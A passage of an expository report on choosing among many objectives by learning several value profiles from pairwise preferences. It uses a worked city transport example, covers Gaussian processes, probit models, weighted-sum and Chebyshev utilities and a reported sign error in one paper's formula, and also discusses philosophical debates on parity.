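# Choosing among many objectives when people's values differ: learning a few value profiles from pairwise preferences

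## Why many objectives call for people's preferences

Multi-objective optimisation is the study of choosing among options that can be better or worse in several respects, called objectives. For example, a car designer wants low weight and good protection in a side impact, and a drug developer wants a strong effect and mild side effects. Improving one objective usually worsens another, so an option that is best on every objective hardly ever exists, and the right choice depends on how much each objective matters to the people concerned. Problems with more than three objectives are called many-objective optimisation. Jiang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Do We Really Need to Approach the Entire Pareto Front*, mention the design of a car cab with up to nine objectives, including cabin space, fuel efficiency and road noise at various speeds.

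Such problems are often harder still because testing an option can be slow or expensive and people can disagree about what matters most. Since about 2020, researchers have tackled these problems with a family of statistical methods. They show people pairs of outcomes, ask which they prefer, and use the answers to decide what to test next. Most of these methods assume that a single set of priorities lies behind all the answers. Dubey, De Peuter and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption in *Active Preference Learning over Latent Preference Archetypes for Many-Objective Bayesian Optimization* and infer several sets of priorities from the same kind of answer.

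The running example is a city that scores each of three transport plans from 0 to 10 on cost, emissions, delay and injury risk. Lower scores are better.

| Plan | Cost | Emissions | Delay | Injury risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Q | 8 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| R | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each of the four measures is an objective, a measured way in which an outcome can be better or worse. Each plan is an option, something the city can choose or test; papers on optimisation usually call it a design or a solution. A plan's row of four scores is its outcome vector. P is cheap but dirty, Q is clean but expensive, and R is middling on all four objectives.

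### How the choice widens

Some choices need no judgement about priorities. Suppose a fourth plan has scores (6, 9, 4, 5). P matches it on delay and beats it on the other three objectives, so nobody who wants low scores has a reason to choose the fourth plan over P. One option dominates another when it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. An option that no other option dominates is non-dominated, or Pareto optimal, and the outcome vectors of all the non-dominated options form the Pareto front. P, Q and R are all non-dominated, because switching from any one of them to another makes at least one objective worse.

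Discarding dominated options is safe as long as an improvement on one objective never makes an outcome worse overall. This removes most of the options when there are two objectives, but very few when there are eight.

If two options have scores that are independent random numbers, each has an even chance of being better on any one objective. The chance that the first option dominates the second, meaning it is better on all $L$ objectives, is therefore $2^{-L}$. *Pareto points in growing dimensions* (Ilienko and Jin, 2026) also uses this figure. The second option is equally likely to dominate the first, so the chance that either dominates the other is $2^{1-L}$, which is 50% for two objectives and under 1% for eight.

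The same reasoning extends to a larger set. Let $M(n,L)$ be the average number of non-dominated options among $n$ random ones with $L$ objectives. Line the options up from best to worst on the last objective. The option in place $i$ can lose only to those ahead of it, and it survives if none of them beats it on the remaining $L-1$ objectives. By symmetry, the chance of that is the average number of survivors among $i$ options with $L-1$ objectives, divided by $i$. Adding up over all places gives

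$$M(n,L)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{M(i,L-1)}{i},\qquad M(n,1)=1.$$

*Simple, efficient maxima-finding algorithms for multidimensional samples* (2009) contains the same relation, stated for points that arrive one at a time. For 100 options it gives these averages:

| Objectives | Chance that one of two options dominates the other | Non-dominated options among 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | about 5 |
| 4 | 12.5% | about 28 |
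| 6 | 3.1% | about 59 |
| 8 | 0.8% | about 82 |

Ilienko and Jin locate the point at which dominance stops removing anything. For $n$ random options, with $n$ large, it lies near $2.885 \ln n$ objectives. Below that number the count of dominated options grows without limit as $n$ grows, and above it the count goes to zero. For 100 options the formula gives about 13 objectives, where on average roughly one option in the whole set is still dominated. (For small sets the exact recursion is the safer guide. The older limit formula that they quote, $(\ln n)^{L-1}/(L-1)!$, gives 16 non-dominated options for four objectives and 100 options, well short of 28.)

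Real scores are not independent draws, so the number of non-dominated options in a particular problem can be higher or lower than the table shows. If two objectives are exactly opposed, those two alone make every option non-dominated. If objectives rise and fall together, the number is lower, because a tenth objective that mostly repeats the ninth makes few more options non-dominated. *An Efficient Evolutionary Algorithm for Few-for-Many Optimization* (2026) notes that in many real problems, whole groups of objectives share similar trade-offs.

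Extra objectives can make part of the task easier. *When More Objectives Make Identification Easier* (Xue, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies how many noisy tests it takes to establish which options are best, once the rule for comparing them is known. In one of its cases there are two options, and each leads the other by the same margin on half of the objectives. To conclude wrongly that one of them is dominated, an experimenter would have to misjudge every objective on which it leads. More objectives make that less likely, and eight require half as many tests as four. The result depends on the margins. If one option leads on every objective, but only very slightly on the last, that small gap determines the number of tests, which can be enormous. Even in the favourable case, the experimenter only learns sooner that neither option is dominated, and the city would still have to choose between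 them.

### Testing when each test is expensive

Finding the non-dominated options can take more tests than is practical. Jiang and colleagues give a standard count, in which a grid that divides each objective into only three steps needs 220 points to represent the front of a ten-objective problem. The same grid needs 20 points for four objectives. They also cite vehicle designs that take about 20 hours each to evaluate. At that rate, 220 evaluations run one after another would take six months, even if every design landed on the front.

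Researchers use two tools to get by with fewer tests, and both recur throughout the rest of this report. The first is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts an unknown function and attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. It starts with an assumption about how closely the scores of any two options are related, usually that similar options have similar scores. Each test result then updates the predictions for related options and reduces their uncertainty.

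Suppose the city's planners expect an emissions score of 5 for any untested plan, with a standard deviation of 2. They measure one plan's score exactly and get 8. For a close variant, whose score has a correlation of 0.9 with the first plan's, the prediction rises to 7.7 and the standard deviation falls to 0.87. For a very different plan, with a correlation of 0.1, the prediction rises only to 5.3 and the standard deviation falls only to 1.99. The updated predictions and their uncertainty make up the posterior, which is the set of probabilities that the model assigns to the unknowns after seeing the data.

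With several objectives, the usual practice is to fit one such model to each. Jiang and colleagues do this, as do Dubey and colleagues, and both groups treat the objectives as independent. This keeps the computation simple but ignores any link between objectives, so a plan's surprisingly high cost doesn't change its predicted delay.

Bayesian optimisation uses these predictions to choose expensive tests one at a time. For a single objective it runs as follows:

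1. Test a handful of options spread across the range of possibilities.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to the results.
3. For each untested option, calculate how useful a test of it would be. The formula for usefulness goes by the name of acquisition function.
4. Test the option with the highest value, add the result to the data, and go back to step 2 until the budget runs out.

Expected improvement, a common acquisition function, is the average amount by which a new option would beat the best result so far, taken over the model's predicted distribution of outcomes, with any failure to beat it counted as zero. Suppose higher is better and the best result so far is 6. Option A is predicted to score 6.1, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and option B is predicted to score 5.5, with a standard deviation of 2. The expected improvement is 0.11 for A and 0.57 for B. B is the better test despite its lower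 prediction, because it has a fair chance of scoring much higher than 6 and a bad result wastes only one test.

With four objectives, the calculation fails because "best result so far" is undefined. If the city has tested P, Q and R, no result counts as the best until somebody supplies a rule for combining the four scores. Such a rule, called a utility function, maps an outcome vector to a single number, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes.

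### Choosing without asking anyone

One way to avoid specifying people's priorities is to search for the whole front and let someone pick from it at the end. Progress is often measured by the hypervolume, the volume of the space of outcomes that the tested options dominate, up to some fixed bad reference point. The hypervolume is larger when the options are both good and varied, but it becomes slow to compute as the number of objectives grows. In experiments by Jiang and colleagues, every method they compared took at most 98 seconds to pick the next test with three or five objectives. With ten, a hypervolume method took about half an hour per test, and its version for noisy scores took more than three hours. The decision-maker must still choose one option from a long list.

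Jiang and colleagues therefore propose to look for one balanced option from the start. Their method sets an ideal point, such as zero on every objective, and picks the tests expected to most reduce the distance between that point and the nearest tested option. They allowed each method 200 tests, repeated every run 30 times, and compared theirs with methods that aim at the whole front, one that aims at its centre, and plain sampling. Their method came closest to the ideal point on all six five-objective benchmarks and a four-objective car design, as expected, since it optimises this distance. The hypervolume of the single best option is stronger evidence because the method does not optimise it directly, and on this measure it matched or beat every other method on all seven problems. Compared with each of the other methods, it also had the larger hypervolume for the whole set of tested options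 on at least three of the seven. When tests are scarce, concentrating on one direction gets closer to the front than spreading out.

Another way to define balance comes from bargaining theory. Binois and colleagues (2020) built a many-objective method on the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a rule for dividing gains among bargainers, and treated each objective as a bargainer. For each objective, the rule takes the gain over a fallback outcome as a proportion of the largest possible gain, and it picks the non-dominated outcome at which these proportions are equal. If the city takes 10 as the fallback and 0 as the ideal on every objective, R achieves half of the possible gain on each. P achieves 80% on cost and only 20% on emissions, and Q the reverse, so the rule picks R.

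Yet "balanced" has more than one meaning, and which city plan is best depends on the meaning chosen. The straight-line distance from (0, 0, 0, 0), which Jiang and colleagues use, is exactly 10 for P, Q and R, so it ranks them equally. They also try two other measures with equal weights. A plain sum of the scores favours P and Q, at 18 each against 20 for R, while judging each plan by its worst score favours R, at 5 against 8 for P and Q. Nobody has told the city to treat the four objectives equally, and an equal weighting is itself a judgement about priorities that may suit no one.

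Another approach, few-for-many optimisation, looks for a small set of options in which at least one does well on each objective. *An Efficient Evolutionary Algorithm for Few-for-Many Optimization* describes sets of fewer than 10 options for more than 100 objectives. P and Q make a perfect set of this kind, since for each objective one of the two has the lowest score of the three plans. This helps a manufacturer that can sell two models, but a city that can build only one plan still has to choose among them.

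### Asking for comparisons

If someone's priorities have to enter, the next choice is when and in what form to ask for them. Huber, Rojas Gonzalez and Astudillo (2025), in *Bayesian preference elicitation for decision support in multi-objective optimization*, distinguish methods by when people are consulted. Asking before any testing is simple, but people then know little about the available trade-offs and can seldom state their priorities in full. Asking afterwards requires finding the whole Pareto front first. In interactive methods, people answer questions during the search, and their answers guide it.

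A planner could ask a resident to rate plan P out of 100, or to state how many points of delay are worth one point of injury risk. Most people find such questions hard. Ozaki, Ishikawa and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization with Active Preference Learning*, argue that saying which of two outcomes is preferable is often much easier than giving the exact value of either. Haltia, Hyvönen and Kaski (2026), in *Elicitation-Augmented Bayesian Optimization*, cite evidence from 2014 that people are more reliable at ranking candidates than at giving them calibrated scores. A comparison here means one question about which of two outcome vectors a person prefers, together with the answer.

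People should compare outcomes, not the technical specifications behind them. *Bayesian Optimization with Preference Exploration using a Monotonic Neural Network Ensemble* (Wang, Branke and Poloczek, 2025) gives the example of a car buyer, who can weigh speed, power and fuel consumption but couldn't make sense of a list of abstract design variables.

The price of an easy question is a thin answer. A comparison reveals which outcome a person prefers and not by how much, and people sometimes answer against their own priorities, especially when the two outcomes are about equally good. The usual way to allow for this is the probit model. It supposes that a person judges each outcome with a small random error, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and names the outcome that seems better at that moment. The difference between two such errors has standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$,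 so the chance that the person prefers outcome $y$ to outcome $y'$ is

$$\Pr(y \text{ preferred to } y')=\Phi\!\left(\frac{U(y)-U(y')}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right),$$

where $U$ is the utility function and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The parameter $\sigma$ sets the response noise, the randomness that the model allows in a person's answers.

To put numbers in, the city needs somebody's priorities. Weights are non-negative numbers that sum to one and express how much each objective counts in a utility function. Suppose that two sets of weights, or value profiles, are common in the city, in the order cost, emissions, delay, injury risk:

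- The economy profile has weights (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and a share of 0.6, meaning that it accounts for 60% of the answers.
- The environment profile has weights (0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1) and a share of 0.4.

For now, let utility be the negative of the weighted average of the scores, so that higher is better. Under the economy profile, P has utility −3.0, R has −5.0 and Q has −6.6. With $\sigma = 1$, a resident with this profile prefers P to R with probability $\Phi(2/\sqrt{2})$, or 92%. If the gap in utility were 0.5 instead of 2, the probability would be 64%, and with no gap it would be 50%.

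A cruder model assumes every answer is equally likely to be wrong. Wang and colleagues reject it as a description of real decisions, because people make most of their mistakes when the alternatives are close. Huber and colleagues replace $\Phi$ with a logistic curve, which behaves in much the same way. All these formulas assume that errors are independent. But a resident who misreads the emissions scale will err in the same direction every time, and the model will treat the error as a preference.

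### One utility function for everyone

Given the answer model, a computer can use the answers to infer a posterior over the utility functions that probably produced them. Expected improvement then works again, because the calculation can average over both the uncertain scores of an untested option and the uncertain priorities.

The early methods differ mainly in how much they assume about the utility function. Astudillo and Frazier (2020) assume its general form is known and learn only its parameters, such as the weights. Lin, Astudillo and colleagues (2022), in *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes*, alternate between rounds of comparisons and rounds of tests. They leave the form open and model the utility function with a second Gaussian process. Ozaki and colleagues return to a fixed form with unknown weights because a very flexible model may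 need many more answers before it is accurate. They also add another type of question, the improvement request, in which a person looks at one outcome and names the objective that most needs to improve. Shown plan P, a resident with strong environmental priorities would presumably name emissions.

Later work relaxes particular assumptions. Wang and colleagues noticed that a freely fitted Gaussian process can assign lower utility to an outcome that has improved. They replace it with a group of neural networks whose structure prevents this. Their experiments led them to attribute much of the gain in performance to this restriction. They also show people only outcomes that tests have produced. Lin and colleagues had allowed hypothetical outcomes, which can disappoint someone who chooses an unattainable one. Huber and colleagues keep the flexible Gaussian process, test it on problems with up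 to nine objectives, and offer a short menu of options instead of one recommendation, because a limited number of questions always leaves some doubt about a person's priorities.

Haltia and colleagues instead use comparisons as evidence about the options' scores. They assume that the utility function is already known and ask an expert which of two untested options will do better. Their method chooses among all possible questions and tests by expected gain per unit of cost. This avoids a good deal of testing when questions cost little, but the method uses only tests when questions cost a lot or the answers are unreliable.

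With one exception, all of this work assumes a single decision-maker, or a group that the model treats as one. *Preferential Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (Astudillo, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead collects a separate comparison on each objective and never combines the answers into a single utility. One of its intended uses is a joint design by several users with conflicting preferences. Each user's satisfaction can then be a separate objective, and the method searches for the non-dominated options. But the number of these options grows with the number of users, as it does with the number of objectives in the table above. With eight users whose tastes are unrelated, about 82 of 100 options would be non-dominated.

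Pooling everyone's answers causes a different problem. Under the environment profile, P has utility −6.6 and R still has −5.0, so a resident with that profile prefers P to R only 13% of the time, against 92% under the economy profile. With shares of 0.6 for the economy profile and 0.4 for the environment profile, about 60% of all answers favour P. A model with one utility function and the same response noise would fit that figure with a gap of roughly 0.4 in favour of P, as if everyone mildly preferred P and often answered by mistake. The actual gap is 2.0 under the economy profile and −1.6 under the environment profile. Dubey and colleagues argue that compressing different priorities into one function blurs the estimates, wastes questions and can send later tests towards the wrong part of the front.

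## Turning values into objectives and a utility function

Before a method can infer people's priorities, somebody has to choose the objectives, put them on scales, and pick a rule that combines the scores using a set of weights. Analysts usually do all this before they ask people any questions. Each of these seemingly technical choices can change which option comes out best.

### From values to scores

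A computer can use values such as comfort, safety and clean air only if they are expressed as numbers. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, did this for a survey of Swiss train travellers. The survey described each route by its travel time, cost, number of changes and headway (the interval between trains). The researchers assumed that time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort guided the travellers. They used travel time and cost as direct measures of the two kinds of efficiency. For comfort, they wrote their own rule that a route is more comfortable if it has both a shorter headway and fewer changes.

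Objectives also need a common direction. Dubey and colleagues use the design of a plastics plant as a test case, where return on investment should be high but six kinds of damage, such as global warming and human toxicity, should be low. The easiest fix is to convert every objective into a burden, a score that is better when lower, by measuring how far it falls short of the best value on its scale. On a scale from 0 to 20%, a return of 12% falls short by 8 of the 20 points, so its burden is 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The city's four scores are already burdens.

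### Two rules for combining the scores

The simplest utility function is the weighted sum. For burdens $y_1,\dots,y_L$ and weights $w_1,\dots,w_L$ it is

$$U_{\text{sum}}(y,w)=-\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} w_\ell\, y_\ell .$$

The weights act as fixed exchange rates between objectives. Under the economy profile, with weights (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), saving one point of cost makes up for seven extra points of emissions, however high the plan's emissions already are.

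R is non-dominated, but no weighted sum makes it the city's single best plan. The average of P and Q is (5, 5, 4, 4), which matches R on cost and emissions and beats it on delay and injury risk. The average's utility is halfway between those of P and Q, so the better of those two plans scores at least as high as the average, which scores at least as high as R. This holds even though nobody can build the average plan. R can tie with P and Q only if delay and injury risk have zero weight and cost and emissions have equal weight. As the weight on cost overtakes the weight on emissions, the recommendation jumps from Q directly to P.

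Ozaki and colleagues avoid the weighted sum partly for this reason. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) uses it, but its experiments could not have exposed the problem. All the simulated people had a favourite on the convex part of the Pareto front, which weighted sums can reach, so none of them resembled a resident who likes R.

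The Chebyshev utility judges an outcome by its worst weighted burden:

$$U_{\text{Ch}}(y,w)=-\max_{\ell}\; w_\ell\, y_\ell .$$

With equal weights of 0.25, this makes R the best plan.

| Weights | Rule | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Weighted sum | −4.5 | −4.5 | −5.0 |
| Equal | Chebyshev | −2.0 | −2.0 | −1.25 |
| Economy | Weighted sum | −3.0 | −6.6 | −5.0 |
| Economy | Chebyshev | −1.4 | −5.6 | −3.5 |

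If delay and injury risk have weights of 0.1 each, R stays ahead as long as neither cost nor emissions weighs more than 1.6 times as much as the other.

For any non-dominated option with burdens above zero, there are weights under which no other option has a higher Chebyshev utility. Each weight is proportional to one divided by the option's burden on that objective, which makes all the option's weighted burdens equal. Another option could have a higher utility only if all its weighted burdens were below that shared value. It would then be better on every objective and would dominate the first option, which is impossible. For P, these weights are 4/9, 1/9, 2/9 and 2/9.

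However, the Chebyshev utility ignores everything except the worst weighted burden. Under the economy profile, cost alone fixes P's utility at −1.4. A cleaner version of P, with emissions of 2 instead of 8, has the same utility even though it dominates P, so the probit model predicts that residents are equally likely to choose either plan. Ozaki and colleagues mention a common fix, the augmented Chebyshev utility, which adds a small multiple of the weighted sum. With a multiple of 0.05, P's utility is −1.55 and the cleaner version's is −1.52. The cleaner plan now ranks higher, but with $\sigma = 1$ the predicted chance that a resident picks it is still only 51%.

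### How the scales and the list affect the result

The cost scores depend on someone's choice of worst case, the cost that scores 10. If that cost were twice as high, every plan's cost score would halve, to 1 for P, 4 for Q and 2.5 for R. With equal weights, Q would then win outright under both rules.

Inferring the weights from comparisons reduces this problem. Residents who understand the new scale still prefer the same plans, so the inferred weight on cost doubles relative to the others, and the economy profile becomes roughly (0.82, 0.06, 0.06, 0.06). A weight of 70% on cost therefore depends on both the person and the scale, and profiles from two surveys with different scales are not comparable. In Bayesian optimisation, the range of achievable scores is unknown at the start, so analysts may be tempted to rescale as results come in. Each rescaling changes the meaning of the weights inferred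 so far, so it is safer to fix the scales before collecting any comparisons.

The Chebyshev utility also depends on where zero lies. Suppose the city adopts a stricter baseline for delay that adds 4 points to every plan's delay score. All the weighted sums shift by the same amount, so their order doesn't change. Under the Chebyshev utility with equal weights, R drops to −2.25 while P and Q stay at −2, so R is no longer the best. Ozaki and colleagues allow scores to be measured from a reference point on each objective. The decision-maker can state these points, or the model can estimate them along with the weights, but then it has more unknowns to learn from the same answers.

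Splitting an objective in two can matter just as much. Suppose the city replaces emissions with carbon dioxide and nitrogen oxides, gives each new objective half the old weight, and every plan scores the same on both as it did on emissions. The weighted sum doesn't change. Under the Chebyshev utility, however, each new objective counts half as much as emissions did, so P rises from −2 to −1 and overtakes R, which has −1.25.

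The number of objectives on the list affects their weights before anyone answers a question. Ozaki's and Dubey's groups both start from a Dirichlet prior, a standard probability distribution over sets of weights that sum to one. If the prior treats all objectives alike, it gives each of the plastics plant's seven objectives an average weight of one seventh. Damage then starts with six times as much weight as profit, only because the list has six kinds of damage. Enough answers will correct this, but these methods are meant to ask few questions.

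### A sign problem in the published formula

Ozaki and colleagues use objectives for which higher scores are better, and their Chebyshev utility is the minimum of $f_\ell/w_\ell$, where $f_\ell$ is the score on objective $\ell$. Dividing by a large weight makes a gain look small, so an important objective is more likely to set the minimum. For burdens, the weight must multiply the score instead, so that a large weight makes the burden look larger.

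Dubey and colleagues minimise their objectives, but both versions of their paper, from March and August 2026, print the utility as

$$U(y,w)=-\min_{\ell}\frac{y_\ell}{w_\ell}.$$

This looks like the formula for gains with a minus sign in front. It scores an outcome by its smallest ratio of burden to weight and ignores the objectives on which the outcome does worse. The proof in the appendix uses a different function for $U$, the minimum of $-y_\ell/w_\ell$, which equals $-\max_\ell y_\ell/w_\ell$. That version uses the largest ratio, but it still divides by the weights, so the objectives with the most weight are the least likely to determine the score.

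Three outcomes are enough to tell the formulas apart. Let the weights be (0.8, 0.2).

| Outcome | Burdens | Printed: $-\min y/w$ | In the proof: $-\max y/w$ | Usual: $-\max wy$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.2, 0.8) | −0.25 | −4 | −0.16 |
| B | (0.8, 0.2) | −1 | −1 | −0.64 |
| C | (0.2, 1.0) | −0.25 | −5 | −0.20 |

Someone who puts 80% of the weight on the left-hand objective should prefer A to B, and anyone should prefer A to C, because A dominates C. The printed formula correctly ranks A above B but ties A with C. The formula in the proof ranks A above C but puts B first, even though the weights favor A. For the city under the economy profile, the proof's formula ranks Q first, R second and P last, the reverse of the correct order.

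The slip does not invalidate the lemma in which it occurs. The lemma states that a small change in the burdens or the weights changes the utility by no more than a fixed multiple of that change. Each ratio $y_\ell/w_\ell$ has this property if the burdens are bounded and no weight is close to zero, and taking the minimum or maximum of several such functions preserves it. The usual formula has the property even without a lower limit on the weights, since it never divides by them. But a guarantee of finding the best option under a utility is of little use if that utility ranks options contrary to people's priorities.

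The experiments may not have used the printed formula, because an error in the paper might not be in the code. Good simulation results wouldn't show which formula was used, since the method can do well with any of the three if the simulated answers, the inference and the final scoring all share it. But the formula does change what a profile means. Under the proof's formula, a profile with 80% of its weight on the environment would belong to someone who hardly cares about it. Anyone building on the method should look for released code or a later version before drawing conclusions, and can use A, B and C as a quick test.

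### Whether people can rank every pair

Even with a correct formula, a utility function assumes that, of any two outcomes, one is better or they are exactly equal, because it gives every outcome a number. Ruth Chang's *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) opens with comparisons that seem not to fit this assumption, such as whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative, or whether to become an accountant or a skydiver. People may agree on what is relevant and still conclude only that each alternative is better in some respects. Comparing two non-dominated plans presents the same difficulty.

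The main argument against complete rankings is the small-improvement argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* illustrates with Joseph Raz's choice between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Applied to the city, it goes like this:

1. A resident judges that neither P nor Q is better than the other.
2. P+, a version of P with a delay of 3.9 instead of 4, is better than P.
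3. P+ is still not better than Q, since such a small change doesn't settle so large a question.
4. If P and Q were exactly equal, P+ would have to be better than Q. So P is neither better than Q, nor worse, nor equal to it.

No single utility function fits these judgements. A weighted sum that scores P and Q equally must rank P+ above Q if delay has any weight. The plain Chebyshev utility with equal weights gives all three plans −2, which satisfies step 3 only by violating step 2.

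Some philosophers reply that the plans do have a true ranking and the resident lacks the information to know it. Others, including John Broome, attribute the puzzle to vagueness. "Better" has borderline cases, as "bald" does, so it may be indeterminate whether P is better than, worse than or equal to Q. Broome also argues that vagueness rules out incommensurability, but the Encyclopedia reports many counterexamples to the principle he relies on.

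Chang accepts the small-improvement argument but holds that such things are comparable, because they stand in a fourth relation, parity. She imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, from Michelangelo down to someone clearly worse than Mozart. She argues that Mozart is comparable with the last sculptor, and that a small difference in one respect can't make a comparable pair incomparable, so, step by step, Mozart must be comparable with Michelangelo too. Elson, in *Heaps and Chains* (2014), objects that the argument exploits the vagueness of "comparable", much as one can "prove" that a single grain is a heap by removing grains one at a time. Andersson, in *Parity and Comparability* (2016), suspects that the small-difference principle assumes what Chang needs to prove. Even if both objections succeed, they don't refute the small-improvement argument, which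 is the one that threatens utility functions.

A resident who finds P and Q on a par, and who may not answer "undecided", will choose arbitrarily, and the model will infer a near tie. A tiny improvement like P+ can't expose the error, because the model predicts close to 50% for that comparison too, but a large improvement can. With equal weights, a weighted sum and $\sigma = 1$, the model predicts that cutting P's delay from 4 to 0 will raise the chance of choosing it over Q from 50% to 76%. If the resident still finds the two plans on a par, the actual chance may stay near 50%. The model can match that only by lowering the weight on delay or raising the response noise, and either change distorts its predictions for comparisons that the resident finds easy.

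Chang argues in *Parity, interval value, and choice*, with a mathematical proof, that parity cannot be represented by giving each option a range of utilities and calling two options on a par when their ranges overlap. The uncertainty in a Bayesian posterior cannot represent parity either, because it shrinks as answers accumulate, while parity would remain however much anyone learned.

A set of value profiles comes closer. In Wlodek Rabinowicz's account, as described in the Encyclopedia, one thing is better than another if preferring it is rationally required, and two things are on a par if either preference is rationally permissible. Suppose a resident regards both the economy and the environment profile as reasonable. With weighted sums, both profiles rank P+ above P, but they differ on whether either option is better than Q. No single utility function can produce this pattern. However,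 Dubey and colleagues treat the profiles as priorities that are active at different times and average them to choose an option, which produces a single complete ranking again.

A complete ranking also has a practical advantage, whether or not some options really are on a par. Someone who switches freely between options on a par can move from plan P to a slightly worse version of plan Q, and then to a slightly worse version of P that is plainly inferior to the original. A city that sticks to one utility function can't make this mistake. Broome replies that such switching is irrational only if the person still endorses the first decision when making the second. But a council that reviews its transport plan every few years might reasonably want to avoid ending up with a worse plan even if it has disowned its earlier decisions.

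Parity can undermine even dominance, depending on how dominance is defined. Brian Hedden points out that many authors define it with "not worse" instead of "at least as good". If parity exists, "not worse" is a weaker requirement, and the resulting principle leads to cycles in which each option is better than the next and the last is better than the first. These cycles can't arise with numerical scores, because "not worse" and "at least as good" mean the same thing on a number scale, but they can arise when an objective is a judgement such as comfort, on which two train routes might be on a par.

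### Limits, priorities and other kinds of trade-off

A person can rank every pair of outcomes consistently and still not fit either formula. Suppose a resident puts injury risk first and looks at the other objectives only to break ties. James Griffin calls this trumping, where any amount of one value outweighs any amount of another. If the smallest difference in injury risk is 0.1 points and the other scores can differ by up to 10, a weighted sum reproduces this ordering once injury risk has a weight above 0.99. If the differences can be arbitrarily small, no weight is large enough. Even when a weight above 0.99 is enough, it leaves less than 0.01 for the other objectives. If two equally safe plans differ in cost by 10 points, the probit model with $\sigma = 1$ gives the cheaper plan only a 53% chance of being chosen, although this resident would always choose it.

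Limits cause a similar problem. A resident who rejects any plan scoring above 6 on any objective, and compares the remaining plans by total score, will reject P and Q and accept R. The Chebyshev utility with equal weights also ranks R above P and Q. But the resident would much prefer a plan with scores (5.9, 0, 0, 0) to R, while the Chebyshev utility ranks R higher. Other people stop caring about an objective once its score is good enough. Still others would give up anything to bring delay down to 3, but nothing to bring it lower. In all these cases, the importance of an objective depends on the scores, which a fixed set of weights cannot represent.

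If the analyst knows about a limit, they can simply remove the options that break it before any weighting, or count every delay of 4 or less as zero. An unknown limit calls for a more flexible utility function. Ozaki and colleagues suggest a Gaussian process restricted so that utility never falls when an objective improves, but this requires more questions. Learning several profiles requires more still, because the answers are split among them. If the city collects 100 answers and the environment profile accounts for 40% of them, only about 40 carry any information about that profile's shape. Simple formulas are also easier to debate. A council can discuss whether cost deserves 70% of the weight, but it would struggle to discuss the shape of a four-dimensional function. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues say they use weighted sums because these are simple and easy to interpret.

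### Whether the objectives mean the same to everyone

Both papers by Holgado-Sánchez's group separate what a value means from how much it matters. They call the meaning of a value its grounding, which ranks the options by how well they serve that value. Weights describe how much each value matters to a person or group. Their central assumption is a social grounding, which means that people in a society largely agree on what each value means but weight the values differently. In the 2026 paper, the group acknowledges that individual groundings may differ but argues that many fields, such as medicine, have a near-consensus. Dubey and colleagues implicitly make the same assumption, since every profile in their model applies to the same scores.

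Where the assumption fails, the method can infer the wrong values. Suppose two residents both have the environment profile. One understands emissions as carbon dioxide, on which P scores 8, and the other as air quality in the street, on which P would score 2. Under the weighted sum, the first prefers R to P 87% of the time, and the second prefers P to R 97% of the time. The economy profile predicts a preference for P 92% of the time, so from this comparison the method would infer that the second resident wants to save money.

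The Swiss survey does not show that travellers agree on what efficiency and comfort mean. In it, 388 people each made nine choices between two train routes. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues report a coherence of 1.000, where coherence is the average share of people's value-by-value comparisons that the common grounding reproduces. But the survey asked only which route people would take, and the researchers generated the value-by-value comparisons from their own definitions of efficiency and comfort. The perfect score therefore shows only that a neural network learned those definitions. A traveller for whom comfort means a seat or a quiet carriage could not have lowered it.

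The same study also illustrates the risk of leaving a value partly undefined. In 28% of the cases, one route had the shorter headway and the other had fewer changes, and the researchers left the network to determine which was more comfortable. When they fitted one set of weights to everybody, comfort received 99% of the weight, and the result reproduced about 81% of the choices. They suspect that the model fitted the choices by adjusting what counted as comfortable in those 28% of cases. If so, "comfort" partly meant whatever made people choose a route, and the 99% is weak evidence of how much Swiss travellers care about comfort in the ordinary sense.

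The procedure in the 2026 paper could test the assumption properly, because it asks each person which alternative better serves each value, as well as which one they prefer overall. The paper applies it only to simulated people, who all share one grounding by design. Even with this shared grounding, coherence in a simulated driving task reached only 0.748 for comfort, compared with 0.883 for safety. With real people, a figure like 0.75 could therefore mean either that they disagree about comfort or that comfort is hard to learn. To find out which, researchers would have to directly compare different people's answers on the same pairs.

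A simpler precaution is to use objectives that leave little room for interpretation. If the city lists tonnes of carbon dioxide and the concentration of fine particles separately, the two residents no longer disagree about what "emissions" means and differ only in their weights, which the method can infer. This works well for quantities measured in money, tonnes or minutes, but much less well for fairness or beauty. It also lengthens the list of objectives, which adds weights to learn and, under the Chebyshev utility, changes the balance between the old objectives and the new ones.

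## Fitting a few value profiles to the answers

Once the objectives, scales and utility formula are set, the main unknowns are the weights. Inferring several sets of weights is harder than inferring one, because nobody records which priorities led to which answer. If the city collects 100 comparisons, each a choice between two outcomes, the method has to estimate from them how many value profiles there are, how common each profile is and what its weights are.

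### How the model produces an answer

Dubey and colleagues write down a process that could have generated the answers and then infer its unknowns. The process has four steps:

1. Divide a total share of 1 among the profiles.
2. Draw a set of weights for each profile from a Dirichlet distribution.
3. For each comparison, pick one profile at random, with probability equal to its share. This choice is the comparison's hidden label.
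4. Generate the answer with the probit model, using the utilities of the chosen profile.

Step 1 works like breaking a stick of length 1. The model breaks off a random fraction $v_1$ for the first profile, then a random fraction $v_2$ of the remainder for the second, and so on, so the share of profile $k$ is

$$\eta_k = v_k\prod_{i<k}(1-v_i),\qquad v_k\sim\text{Beta}(1,\alpha).$$

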